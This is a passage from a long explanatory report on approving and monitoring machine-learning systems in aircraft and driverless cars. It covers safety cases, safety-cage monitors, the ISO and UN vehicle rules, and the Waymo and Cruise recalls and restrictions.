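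The other complaint is that the rules reward paperwork. The FAA is one of the critics, and is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished network. The concern is well founded, because even perfect records of the training process would not have shown which of D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image-recognition networks was the best and which was the worst.

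One alternative, which the FAA helped to develop, is to ask for an argument that the system has three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the written behaviour is what people want.
- **Correctness:** the system does what is written, under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm.

Applicants can support each of the three properties however they like. Luettig and colleagues tried both approaches on their lamp system. The system met key objectives in EASA's guidance, though many others didn't apply because they concerned human users. Arguing for the three properties uncovered several reasons to doubt the learned part. One small system is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a reviewer who has to attack an argument may notice things that a reviewer using a checklist would miss. The drawback is that two reviewers may disagree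 about whether an argument is good enough.

### Putting a simple monitor in charge

Developers can also try to avoid the problem by giving the learned part less authority. The *Machine Learning Handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, recommends a version of this called a "safety cage". In a typical design, the learned part proposes an action, and a short conventional program, the monitor, checks it against fixed limits and switches to a simple backup if the action is outside them. Engineers can certify the monitor, the switch and the backup under DO-178C, because people wrote all three from requirements.

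American F-16 fighters carry a similar system that guards against pilot error. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. If a crash is moments away and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved several pilots, including some who had passed out. It works well because the danger is easy to calculate and the same escape maneuver is nearly always right.

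A runway detector is harder to monitor, because a simple monitor that could always locate the runway would make the network unnecessary. A monitor could compare the camera-based estimate with satellite navigation and make the aircraft climb away if they differ by more than 50 metres. This check works only while satellite signals are available, and one reason to want the camera is that those signals can fail or be jammed.

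Multiplying the failure rates of the detector and its monitor can also understate the risk. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 100,000. The product is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the airliner limit, but it is valid only if the two fail independently. They may not, because both may rely on the same airport map. To demonstrate the monitor's miss rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 dangerous errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all.

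False alarms matter too. If the detector is dangerously wrong on one landing in 10,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm on one in 100, about a hundred aircraft will climb away needlessly for each one that needed to. Climbing away is usually safe, but less so for an aircraft that is short of fuel.

Some monitors are themselves learned. In the lamp system, one network reconstructs the measurements from a compressed version, and the system rejects a device if the reconstruction differs too much from the original measurements. This is a sensible way to catch unfamiliar equipment, since powering the wrong device might start a fire, but it gives the developer a second network to get approved.

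A monitor also catches only the dangers that its designers listed. A learned autopilot could stay within every limit on speed, bank and height and still fly to the wrong airport. Testers can search for flights that end badly without setting off the monitor, and each one they find may lead to a new limit.

Even a good monitor may not make the learned part easier to approve. Aviation's standards often let engineers assign a lower assurance level to a part when an independent part protects against its failures. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the level of a learned component just because it belongs to a larger system, and the FAA didn't lower the level for Collins's network either. Adding a monitor may therefore make the aircraft safer but barely reduce the developer's work on the network.

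## Seeking approval for a driverless car

Learned components already drive paying passengers around American cities, although aviation's draft rules would bar them from equally critical jobs in aircraft. Carmakers have three main safety standards, but none sets tests that every driverless car must pass. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for such cars, which also rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case than on fixed tests. The United States voted for the rules, but under American law, manufacturers certify their own cars.

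### Three standards and the Cruise crash

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults, meaning that a part breaks or the software departs from its requirements. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. Steering that locks at motorway speed would normally be level D, and engineers then aim for less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. A driverless car has no driver to intervene, so more of its hazards fall into the strict levels.

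Exponent found no hardware or software fault behind Cruise's crash in San Francisco, so engineers who looked only for faults could have missed the danger. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a car causes while everything in it works as designed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) likewise distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns hazards from malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection, fog, or a foreseeable mistake by another road user.

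Engineers using ISO 21448 sort situations by whether the car handles them safely and whether the team knows about them. For an imaginary car, the four areas might include these:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car stops | Low sun blinds the camera |
| **Unknown** | A pedestrian crosses in a carnival costume, which nobody has tested, but the car would stop | Two people carry a large mirror across the road, and the car would drive into it |

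Engineers test the known situations against requirements. When the car handles one badly, they improve the design or narrow the operational design domain. They also have to look for unknown situations, for example by driving on real roads or randomly varying simulations. Exploratory testing is therefore a formal part of the standard. Each dangerous situation it uncovers becomes a known one, which engineers can then address and test.

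Nobody can measure how much danger remains unknown, and whether a danger counts as known depends on who in the company knows about it. Uber's trainers, for example, already knew about jaywalkers, so the company needed two departments to talk to each other rather than more exploration.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole safety case. Koopman led the work on the first draft. The standard has long lists of topics, including maps, maintenance and remote staff, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It doesn't set a stopping distance or crash rate. Somebody independent of the design team then assesses the safety case. Developers can use their work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as evidence.

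In Cruise's case, those topics would have led a reviewer to ask what happens when the map is wrong about the edge of a lane, and whether the taxi should wait for its remote staff before moving. Lists like these work well against forgetfulness but less well against complacency, because a company can deal with any topic in a sentence.

### One branch of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to show that its taxi is acceptably safe on the mapped streets of one city. One branch of its safety case might rest on the claim that the taxi won't drive off with an injured person underneath. The company argues that this follows from three narrower claims:

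- The taxi notices whenever it has hit a person.
- It then stays where it is until a remote worker has looked around it and released it.
- Staying there doesn't put anyone in greater danger.

To support the first two, engineers write a requirement that after hitting a person the taxi must stop and then move no more than 10 centimetres before its release. They choose ten positions for a dummy and three speeds, and run each combination ten times on a track. The taxi passes all 300 trials. If real collisions were like these, the engineers could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 100.

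A reviewer can challenge that condition, because the engineers chose the ten positions, and perhaps one real collision in twenty leaves the victim in some other position. The taxi could then fail in 5% of real collisions and still pass every trial. The reviewer might also ask whether the remote worker knew about the tests and was paying unusual attention, or whether the software has changed since. The requirement may be wrong too, since a taxi that stops on a level crossing shouldn't wait for anyone.

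Now suppose the company supports the same claims with a search. A program varies the victim's posture, the point of impact and the speed, and looks for runs in which the taxi moves after the collision. In 20,000 simulated collisions, it finds 14 such runs. In all of them, the corner of the bumper knocks over a crouching person, and the software misclassifies the bump as a kerb. Engineers fit a contact sensor under the bumper and add the 14 cases to their fixed tests. A second search of 20,000 collisions finds none.

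The reviewer can still raise other objections, though not that the engineers chose only easy positions. The simulator may be unable to show a car dragging someone. Someone may have dismissed other failures as unrealistic, so the reviewer should ask for the complete list of failures. The company also can't calculate a failure rate from the second search, because the program didn't sample real collisions at random. The company can check whether the second search is able to find the crouching victim by running it again with the new sensor switched off. If the search doesn't find the victim then, its clean result with the sensor on means very little.

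Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a step in the argument. The crouching victim is a defeater for the argument from the 300 track trials, because none of the ten positions tested was at the corner of the bumper. The company should add an eleventh position there and repeat the trials with a real car, which would also check the simulator. Exploratory results are probably most useful in a safety case when they show that a claim has too little evidence behind it.

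All three standards apply to this small branch. ISO 26262 covers what happens if the new sensor breaks, ISO 21448 covers mistaking a person for a kerb, and UL 4600 covers whether the company employs enough remote workers on a Saturday night.

### The two UN rules and their dates

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two nearly identical sets of rules on 24 June 2026, one for each of two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU countries and Japan. Authorities in these countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and the other members accept the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and does not require members to accept each other's approvals. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars,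 says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation No. 185, all in favour, and 13 countries voted for GTR No. 26.

Reports give different dates for when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) said they would do so in roughly one month, and *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) applies that timing to the Global Technical Regulation (GTR). But a GTR places no duties on carmakers until a country writes it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start that process, and to give written notice if it decides it can't.

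Regulation 185 takes longer to become law because the treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives governments six months to object. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to stop it. Otherwise it becomes law at the end of January 2027, so as of December 2026 no authority can grant an approval under it.

### What a maker has to show

Both sets of rules cover cars that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those in which a person must be ready to take over when asked. The car must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and pose no unreasonable risk. The maker has several things to provide:

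| Part of the approval | What it involves | For the taxi that must stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Auditors check how the company finds and handles hazards, from design to retirement | Who decides whether a simulated failure is unrealistic? |
| Safety case | The maker submits claims, arguments and evidence | The branch about injured people |
| Credible testing | The maker shows that its simulator, track and road tests deserve trust | Does a simulated victim stay under the car? |
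| Monitoring | The car records data, and the maker reports serious events and yearly results | Every case in which the taxi moved after a collision |

The audit covers the company rather than the car. Sandhu and colleagues note that it also affects suppliers and software developers. A good audit might have found the gap between Uber's two departments.

The requirement for credible simulation is one of the best features of the rules, since makers can't stage thousands of real collisions. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would require makers to document each simulator's purpose and limits. A maker who had to write "pedestrians disappear after impact" might see the problem before the reviewer did. Under the same amendment, the detailed rules for track tests apply when an authority's "confirmatory track testing is conducted or required", which suggests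 that an authority could approve some cars without such tests.

A car that rewrites its own software on the road would soon differ from the car described in its safety case. Sandhu and colleagues title their paragraph on this "Prohibition on self-modifying AI", but the text describes only an assumption that the software won't learn in the car in ways that change its driving. An assumption is weaker than a ban, though a maker who ignored it would struggle to defend the safety case. Under either, makers can still retrain the software at headquarters and send it out as an update.

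Updates make approval difficult. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how a company manages its AI as a whole, from training data to changes in the model. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), model updates would then not need a new approval. This would save a great deal of work, but an authority would still need some test of each new model, because the same training process can produce networks that behave differently.

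### Fewer tests with a fixed pass mark

In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records. An older rule, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows what a strict criterion looks like. When a slower car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

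v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared closes a gap of v²/12 metres before it matches the other car's speed, and at the original speeds that gap would have lasted v/12 seconds. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for the brakes to take effect. If the difference is 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. Any laboratory can stage this on a track, and everyone will agree on the result.

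No such formula exists for most of what a taxi does in a city. Regulators would need thousands of formulas, and makers could tune their cars to each one, as Volkswagen did with its diesels. Under a safety case, the maker has to explain why its tests suit its own car and its own streets, so an airport shuttle doesn't have to pass tests meant for a lorry. Exploratory results can also count as evidence in a safety case, whereas a rule made up only of fixed tests doesn't take them into account.

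The main loss is certainty, because two authorities may read the same safety case and disagree. Approvals carry over from one country to another, so a maker has a reason to apply to the more lenient authority. The central idea of a competent and careful driver is also open to interpretation. The United Kingdom proposed that makers explain how they apply it, with more than one method allowed, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). One method is to compare the car with a model of a driver, and another is to list how a good driver behaves.

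The maker's choice of standard could decide whether a car passes. Cruise's taxi sped up while a woman was crossing its lane. A maker that counted only the collisions a model driver would have avoided might find nothing wrong, because she cleared the lane. The taxi would fail if the maker instead checked for good driving habits, because it didn't slow down.

Regulation 185 also contains requirements with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessments that match no requirement, which the United Kingdom listed in September 2026. A test engineer would call this a failure of traceability. It can be fixed, and a second phase of drafting has begun. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, sensibly treats the rules as a beginning rather than the "definitive validation of this technology".

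Some countries will probably add their own detail to the UN rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements. These standards may make Chinese approvals more predictable, but would also bring back some of the national differences the UN rules were meant to remove.

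### Europe's rules for shuttles and car parks

The European Union has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Makers have to submit documents on the safety of the design, meet performance requirements, and pass tests. The rules divide scenarios into three groups: ordinary traffic, critical situations such as extreme weather, and failures of the vehicle's own parts.

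The European Commission defines an unreasonable risk as a risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Taken literally, this standard is easier to meet than the UN's, because some drivers of comparable vehicles are tired or looking at their phones. It is also easier to check, because crash records exist for real drivers but not for an ideal one.

Previously, makers using the exemptions for these vehicles could register at most 1,500 of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit for self-parking cars and added tests for them. In one test, testers place an object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of places, including behind a curve and just past the top of a downward ramp. The car must stop, then drive on once the object is gone. The authority sets the pass marks and can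 ask for further scenarios.

Fixed tests suit a car park well, because it has few kinds of situation and the car can always go slower. The rules require the car to avoid every collision with anyone who crosses its path, which would be impossible on a road, but in a car park the maker can choose a speed low enough to comply. Assuming the braking and delay in the lane-keeping formula, a car can stop within two metres only at about 12 km/h or less, although the legal limit is 30 km/h.

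The object in the car's path during the tests is the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The maker specifies this object, and so helps determine how demanding the test is. A car that can't detect a toddler sitting on the ground could therefore be tested with something larger. An alert authority would refuse to accept that, but the regulation relies on the authority to notice it.

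### Self-certification in the United States

An American carmaker doesn't need federal approval before it sells a car. It certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards and have unsafe cars recalled. The standards cover things like brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but none yet specifies how a driverless car must drive. Some states, such as California, require permits for driverless cars.

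NHTSA began work on such a standard on 10 March 2026. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the law requires the standard to be stated in objective terms, with tests that let a manufacturer be sure of meeting it. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, says in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that NHTSA will first seek comments on which "behavioral competencies" a car should have. He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

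Waymo's cars have driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. Regulators could base good objective tests on both failures. For example, testers could park a school bus with its lights flashing, have the car approach at several speeds, and check where it stops. This test would be valuable because regulators could use it on every maker's cars and repeat it after every update. But they know to write it only because cars have already failed on real streets, and it won't reveal problems that haven't appeared yet.

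The law also makes it hard for the United States to copy the rules it voted for. Whether a safety case is convincing is a matter of judgement and is hard to define in objective terms. NHTSA could perhaps require makers to have a safety case without judging its quality. It could also leave the matter to its voluntary guidance, which it is updating. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and management systems, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

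NHTSA has more control over cars that don't meet the existing standards, such as those without a brake pedal. These cars need an exemption, and since June 2025 the agency has been able to attach operating conditions to it and change them later. A company might begin with a few slow vehicles in one district, then ask for more. This closely resembles the dynamic certification that Bakirtzis and colleagues proposed. But a driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals may not need an exemption, so the same software can face less federal scrutiny in that car than in one without a steering wheel.

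### Makers who argue their own case

The most serious objection to safety cases is that the company that wants the approval also writes the argument. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

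Defenders reply that only the maker knows the system well enough to write the argument, and that somebody else then checks it. Any approval relies on the maker's knowledge, and a fixed test doesn't remove the problem, as the "smallest relevant object" shows. But the Nimrod's safety case also had outside advisers. A reviewer who only reads the maker's argument will tend to follow its reasoning. It would be better to give reviewers time on the simulator and let them look for a defeater themselves.

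Safety cases also take a lot of work to keep up to date. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) makes this point about cars whose software takes instructions in ordinary language as well as images from its cameras. Passengers' instructions create new hazards, such as when someone tells the car to hurry. The paper offers reusable templates for the safety argument, which save effort and make it harder to leave out a standard step but can also encourage the box-ticking that Haddon-Cave described.

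### Assessors who may lack the skill

An authority used to measuring headlamps and brakes may struggle to judge a neural network. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a paper from Japan raises concerns about cars trained end to end, including the difficulty of repeating a result and of finding the cause of an accident.

Regulation 185 sets competence requirements for authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to an authority that accepts another country's approval, the United Kingdom answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. That is reasonable, because a small country can't assess every car itself. But it means one weak authority could let a dangerous car into dozens of countries, whose own authorities might lack the expertise to notice.

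Authorities can hire outside technical services, and are developing shared guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets explanations and examples beside each rule. A new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October 2026. The guidance and workshop should narrow the differences between countries. Expertise will still be scarce for some years, because the people who best understand these systems mostly work for the companies that make them.

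### Tesla's sealed file

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches. At Tesla's request, the authority kept its safety review secret. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, discusses this approval alongside two deaths in the United States in October 2025. In both crashes, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a live freeway lane, and another vehicle hit it from behind. In the public versions of Tesla's reports to NHTSA, the account of the crash, the software version and the operating area are blacked out as confidential business information.

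The approval came under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers systems that assist a driver and leaves the driver responsible, rather than under the new rules for driverless cars. The two crashes don't show that the Dutch authority was wrong, because both cars were 2020 models on American roads, and the public can't tell which software they were running or why they stopped. Critics object to this lack of public information. They complain that people also can't find out whether the Dutch review considered a car that stops in a fast lane, even though other European countries were due to vote on the system.

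Companies have some good reasons to keep parts of a safety case secret, but these don't justify hiding the whole argument. Rivals could learn from a full safety case, and if the authority published its own tests, makers could prepare for those alone. The authority has also seen the complete file, even if the public hasn't. But most of the value to rivals lies in the code, the training data and the design details. An authority could publish the claims, the conditions of use, a summary of the results and the doubts that it accepted, and withhold the rest. It is especially hard to justify withholding the software version from a fatal crash report, because without it outsiders can't tell whether a later update fixed the problem.

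## Monitoring after approval and deciding when to restrict the system

An authority approves a driverless car on evidence about the software it runs at the time and the streets its developers have studied. Both change afterwards, and some dangers take millions of miles to appear. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting data on how a system performs after release, so that somebody can act on what earlier tests missed. In one well-documented example, Waymo in 2026 usually noticed failures within days and acted on them, but it was much less successful at preventing them from recurring.

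Monitoring is a loop. The cars record events, and the company reports the serious ones and groups those that seem related. Somebody then decides whether to repair the software, keep the cars out of certain conditions or take them off the road, and engineers check whether the decision worked.

### What to record and report

To find out why a robotaxi drove into a freeway lane closed for roadworks, engineers need the software and map versions, the sensor data, how the software classified the cones, and which other paths it evaluated. They also need to know whether workers were present and whether remote staff stepped in.

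A car can't keep everything it senses, so engineers set triggers, such as hard braking or contact, that save the data around an event. But a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't save a record of entering it. The company has to find such cases in other ways, such as by comparing the cars' routes with published lists of closures or making it easy for police, passengers and road crews to complain.

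It also needs to count the closures that its cars handled correctly, because ten wrong entries would be alarming out of a thousand closures, but out of a million they might be fewer than human drivers would make.

American regulators require companies to report crashes, and a report can lead directly to an investigation. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, cites one of these mandatory reports as the reason. Crash reporting works for collisions but not for near misses, such as a car speeding past road workers without hitting anyone. The new UN rules will also require manufacturers to report results every year, which may help if those results include near misses.

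### Three attempts to fix one problem

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway roadworks, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, the company's Field Safety Committee reacted by restricting freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

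Waymo identified two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause resembles Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre, in which a precaution against one danger led the car into another.

On 8 June, a separate group at Waymo, the Safety Board, decided to recall 3,871 cars. Waymo owns all its cars, so it could carry out the recall by sending them new software. The update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff help more. It began sending the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

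In the autumn, the cars began entering closed lanes again. Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Repair | What Waymo changed | Next reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| After the April incidents | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Seven cars on 18 May |
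| June recall | Recognition of construction zones, priorities and speed | Eight incidents from 1 October to 6 November |
| Update of 6 November | Exposure to closed freeway lanes | Three cars on 9 November |

The recall documents place the three-car incident after the last update, although some reports date it to 5 November, before the update. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the documents as describing an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", followed by the incident a few days later. The California DMV's account also fits 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on Tuesday 17 November, says the incident happened "last week", which excludes 5 November. The date matters because an incident on 9 November means that the third repair failed within three days.

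The June update may still have helped. If the cars passed 10,000 closures that autumn, eight wrong entries would be a rate of less than one in a thousand, perhaps a large improvement on the spring. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how many closures the cars passed. The reported incidents begin more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none over the summer, something probably changed, such as the software, the number of freeway trips or the amount of roadwork. Or Waymo may have started its count in October.

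Confirming a repair takes far more evidence than finding a fault. One car driving into a closed lane is enough to reveal the fault, but to be 95% confident that cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, engineers would need to see them handle 3,000 closures without a mistake. Waymo could collect some of that evidence on a closed track, where staging closures with cones is inexpensive, and some on real freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat.

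The incidents also came in clusters. Sixteen of the entries in April, May and November happened on only four days. If one car mishandles a closure, the next one running the same software probably will too, so the company should block that stretch of road for the whole fleet after the first failure, even before anyone knows the cause. This rule could have prevented up to twelve of the sixteen incidents, depending on how far apart the cars were and how many sites were involved.

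### A school-bus fault that came with an update

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how new software can make old test results unreliable. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two features then combined badly:

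1. A school bus stopped with its red lights flashing, and the Waymo car stopped or slowed for it.
2. The new prediction software led the car to conclude that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The older feature told the car to stop being in the way.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature that moved the car existed before August but had not caused this behaviour. An engineer could have missed the problem by rerunning only the tests of the new prediction software, or by relying on earlier school bus tests because nobody had changed the rules for school buses.

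Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and the company sent out a repair between 5 and 17 November. By then police had issued 12 citations. There were no collisions, but Waymo took eight weeks from the first case to finish the repair, and its filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime. Waymo could have quickly imposed a crude restriction, such as keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the day.

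Waymo's engineers validated the repair before releasing it. A year later, in November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair.

This doesn't necessarily mean the original fault returned. A car can also pass a school bus because it failed to detect the stop arm. Engineers who group events only by cause might close the case once cars stop driving on to get out of a bus's way, even if other causes still put children at risk. They should also group events by the harm they could cause, and keep counting every time a car passes a stopped bus. The same applies to freeways, where Waymo's June recall concerned "construction zones" and its November recall "closed lanes", but road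 workers face much the same danger in both.

### How much to test again

No fleet can repeat all its road miles after every update, but testing only the changed code would probably have missed the school-bus fault. A reasonable middle course is for engineers to list every function that uses the changed part's output and treat earlier evidence about those functions as out of date. For the August release, that list would have included yielding to buses. Evidence about unrelated functions, such as braking on wet roads, can still be used.

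Engineers can miss a connection, so they should still repeat all the fixed tests, including one for every past incident. When they run the old and new software through the same encounters, they should look for any change in what the car decides, even if neither version crashes. For example, the car might now creep forward where it used to wait for a bus. Exploratory testers can then investigate that change by varying how long the bus waits or putting an ambulance behind it.

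When a company releases an update to a few cars first, it should count relevant encounters rather than days or miles. If the new software wrongly passes one in 100 stopped school buses, those cars need to encounter about 300 stopped buses for a 95% chance of showing the fault at least once. In July, when schools are closed, they could drive for weeks and encounter almost none.

An emergency repair needs a shorter version of this process, because delay is also dangerous. The company can restrict the cars while it runs the remaining tests, so that it doesn't have to rush them.

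### Keeping cars away from floods

Waymo restricted its cars much faster after an incident on 20 April 2026. An empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and drove into it at reduced speed. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It recalled 3,791 cars while still developing a final repair.

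This restriction was a good first response because it didn't depend on a quick repair. But it relies on the company knowing where floods are likely, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day. The filing came only sixteen days after the incident, too early to show whether the restriction had worked. NHTSA replied that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and had to file an amended report describing one. The demand was useful because a temporary restriction can easily become permanent if nobody has to say what will replace it.

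Some of Waymo's older repairs may have lasted. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) mentions earlier recalls over collisions with gates, chains and telephone poles, and over confusion about towed vehicles, but no second recall for any of these problems. This is weak evidence, since a fault can return without leading to a recall. Collisions with poles are easy to detect, so engineers can tell fairly soon whether a repair has worked, but it is harder to know how often a car has misunderstood a line of cones.

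### Why the crash rate didn't reveal the danger

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so these incidents added nothing to its crash statistics. Its published comparison with human drivers, which shows far fewer serious crashes for Waymo, also leaves out freeways.

Including freeways wouldn't have helped much. At its pace earlier in the year, the fleet would have driven about 21 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, so the eleven closed-lane incidents would amount to one every 1.9 million miles. If one such incident in a hundred seriously injured somebody, eleven would produce about 0.11 serious crashes on average. Human drivers would have more than four over the same distance on the streets where Waymo operates. The extra danger would hardly change the comparison, but it would fall almost entirely on the few people who work on freeways at night.

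A low overall crash rate is a good reason to let a fleet keep operating, but it doesn't justify tolerating a hazard that the company could avoid. Before the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses, which helps to judge how large the risk is. The board still decided on a recall, which was sensible because the fleet's good record elsewhere doesn't make a child stepping off a bus any safer.

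### California's restriction and the pause elsewhere

About a day after the three cars entered the closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, another Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. He added that this followed restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents. The DMV was right to group the two sets of incidents together.

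The restriction became public on 17 November, and Waymo said the same day that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, lists five areas where Waymo's cars had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The wider pause was reasonable because software that misreads cones in Burlingame may well misread them in Phoenix, where the first incidents of the year took place.

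On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which apparently covered its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes and had no final repair, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. A car had followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. According to Rivers, the fault was that cars didn't stay stopped. Waymo had finished updating the software to fix this on 6 November, which left little time before the filing to see whether the repair would last.

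California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. KQED says the order also covers testing, but Groveman's stated reason concerns driverless operation, so tests with a specialist may still be allowed.

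### Choosing between repair, restriction and withdrawal

The people who can stop the cars should be able to do so before they understand the cause of a problem. Waymo's Field Safety Committee did this in May when it restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents, while the Safety Board took another three weeks to decide on a recall. Lifting a restriction should be harder than imposing one, and after a failed repair, someone outside the company should decide whether to lift it. The company has a commercial reason to resume, and its engineers have already misjudged the problem once.

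A developer and its regulator could agree on rules like these before release:

| What monitoring finds | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only minor harm is likely, and engineers know the cause | Repair the software while the cars keep driving | A car bumps a chain across a driveway |
| Serious harm is possible, in conditions the company can identify beforehand | Keep the cars out of those conditions until the repair has passed its tests | Flooded roads |
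| Serious harm is possible almost anywhere | Withdraw the cars | A car drives off with a person underneath |
| A dangerous failure returns after a repair | Restrict the cars, and let the regulator decide when they may return | Closed freeway lanes |

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. Limiting the taxis to certain neighbourhoods or times of day would not have removed that danger, because a taxi can hit somebody on any street. A regulator may also have to withdraw a system if it can no longer trust the company's reports, since every other response depends on them.

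Restricting a fleet has drawbacks too. Some passengers who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway will go by human-driven car, or take the driverless taxi along slower streets with more pedestrians. These drawbacks are a reason to make the restriction as narrow as the evidence allows. Waymo could perhaps return first to freeways with no planned roadworks, but only if it can also detect unplanned closures, which the May incidents give reason to doubt.

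### Whether a recall is routine

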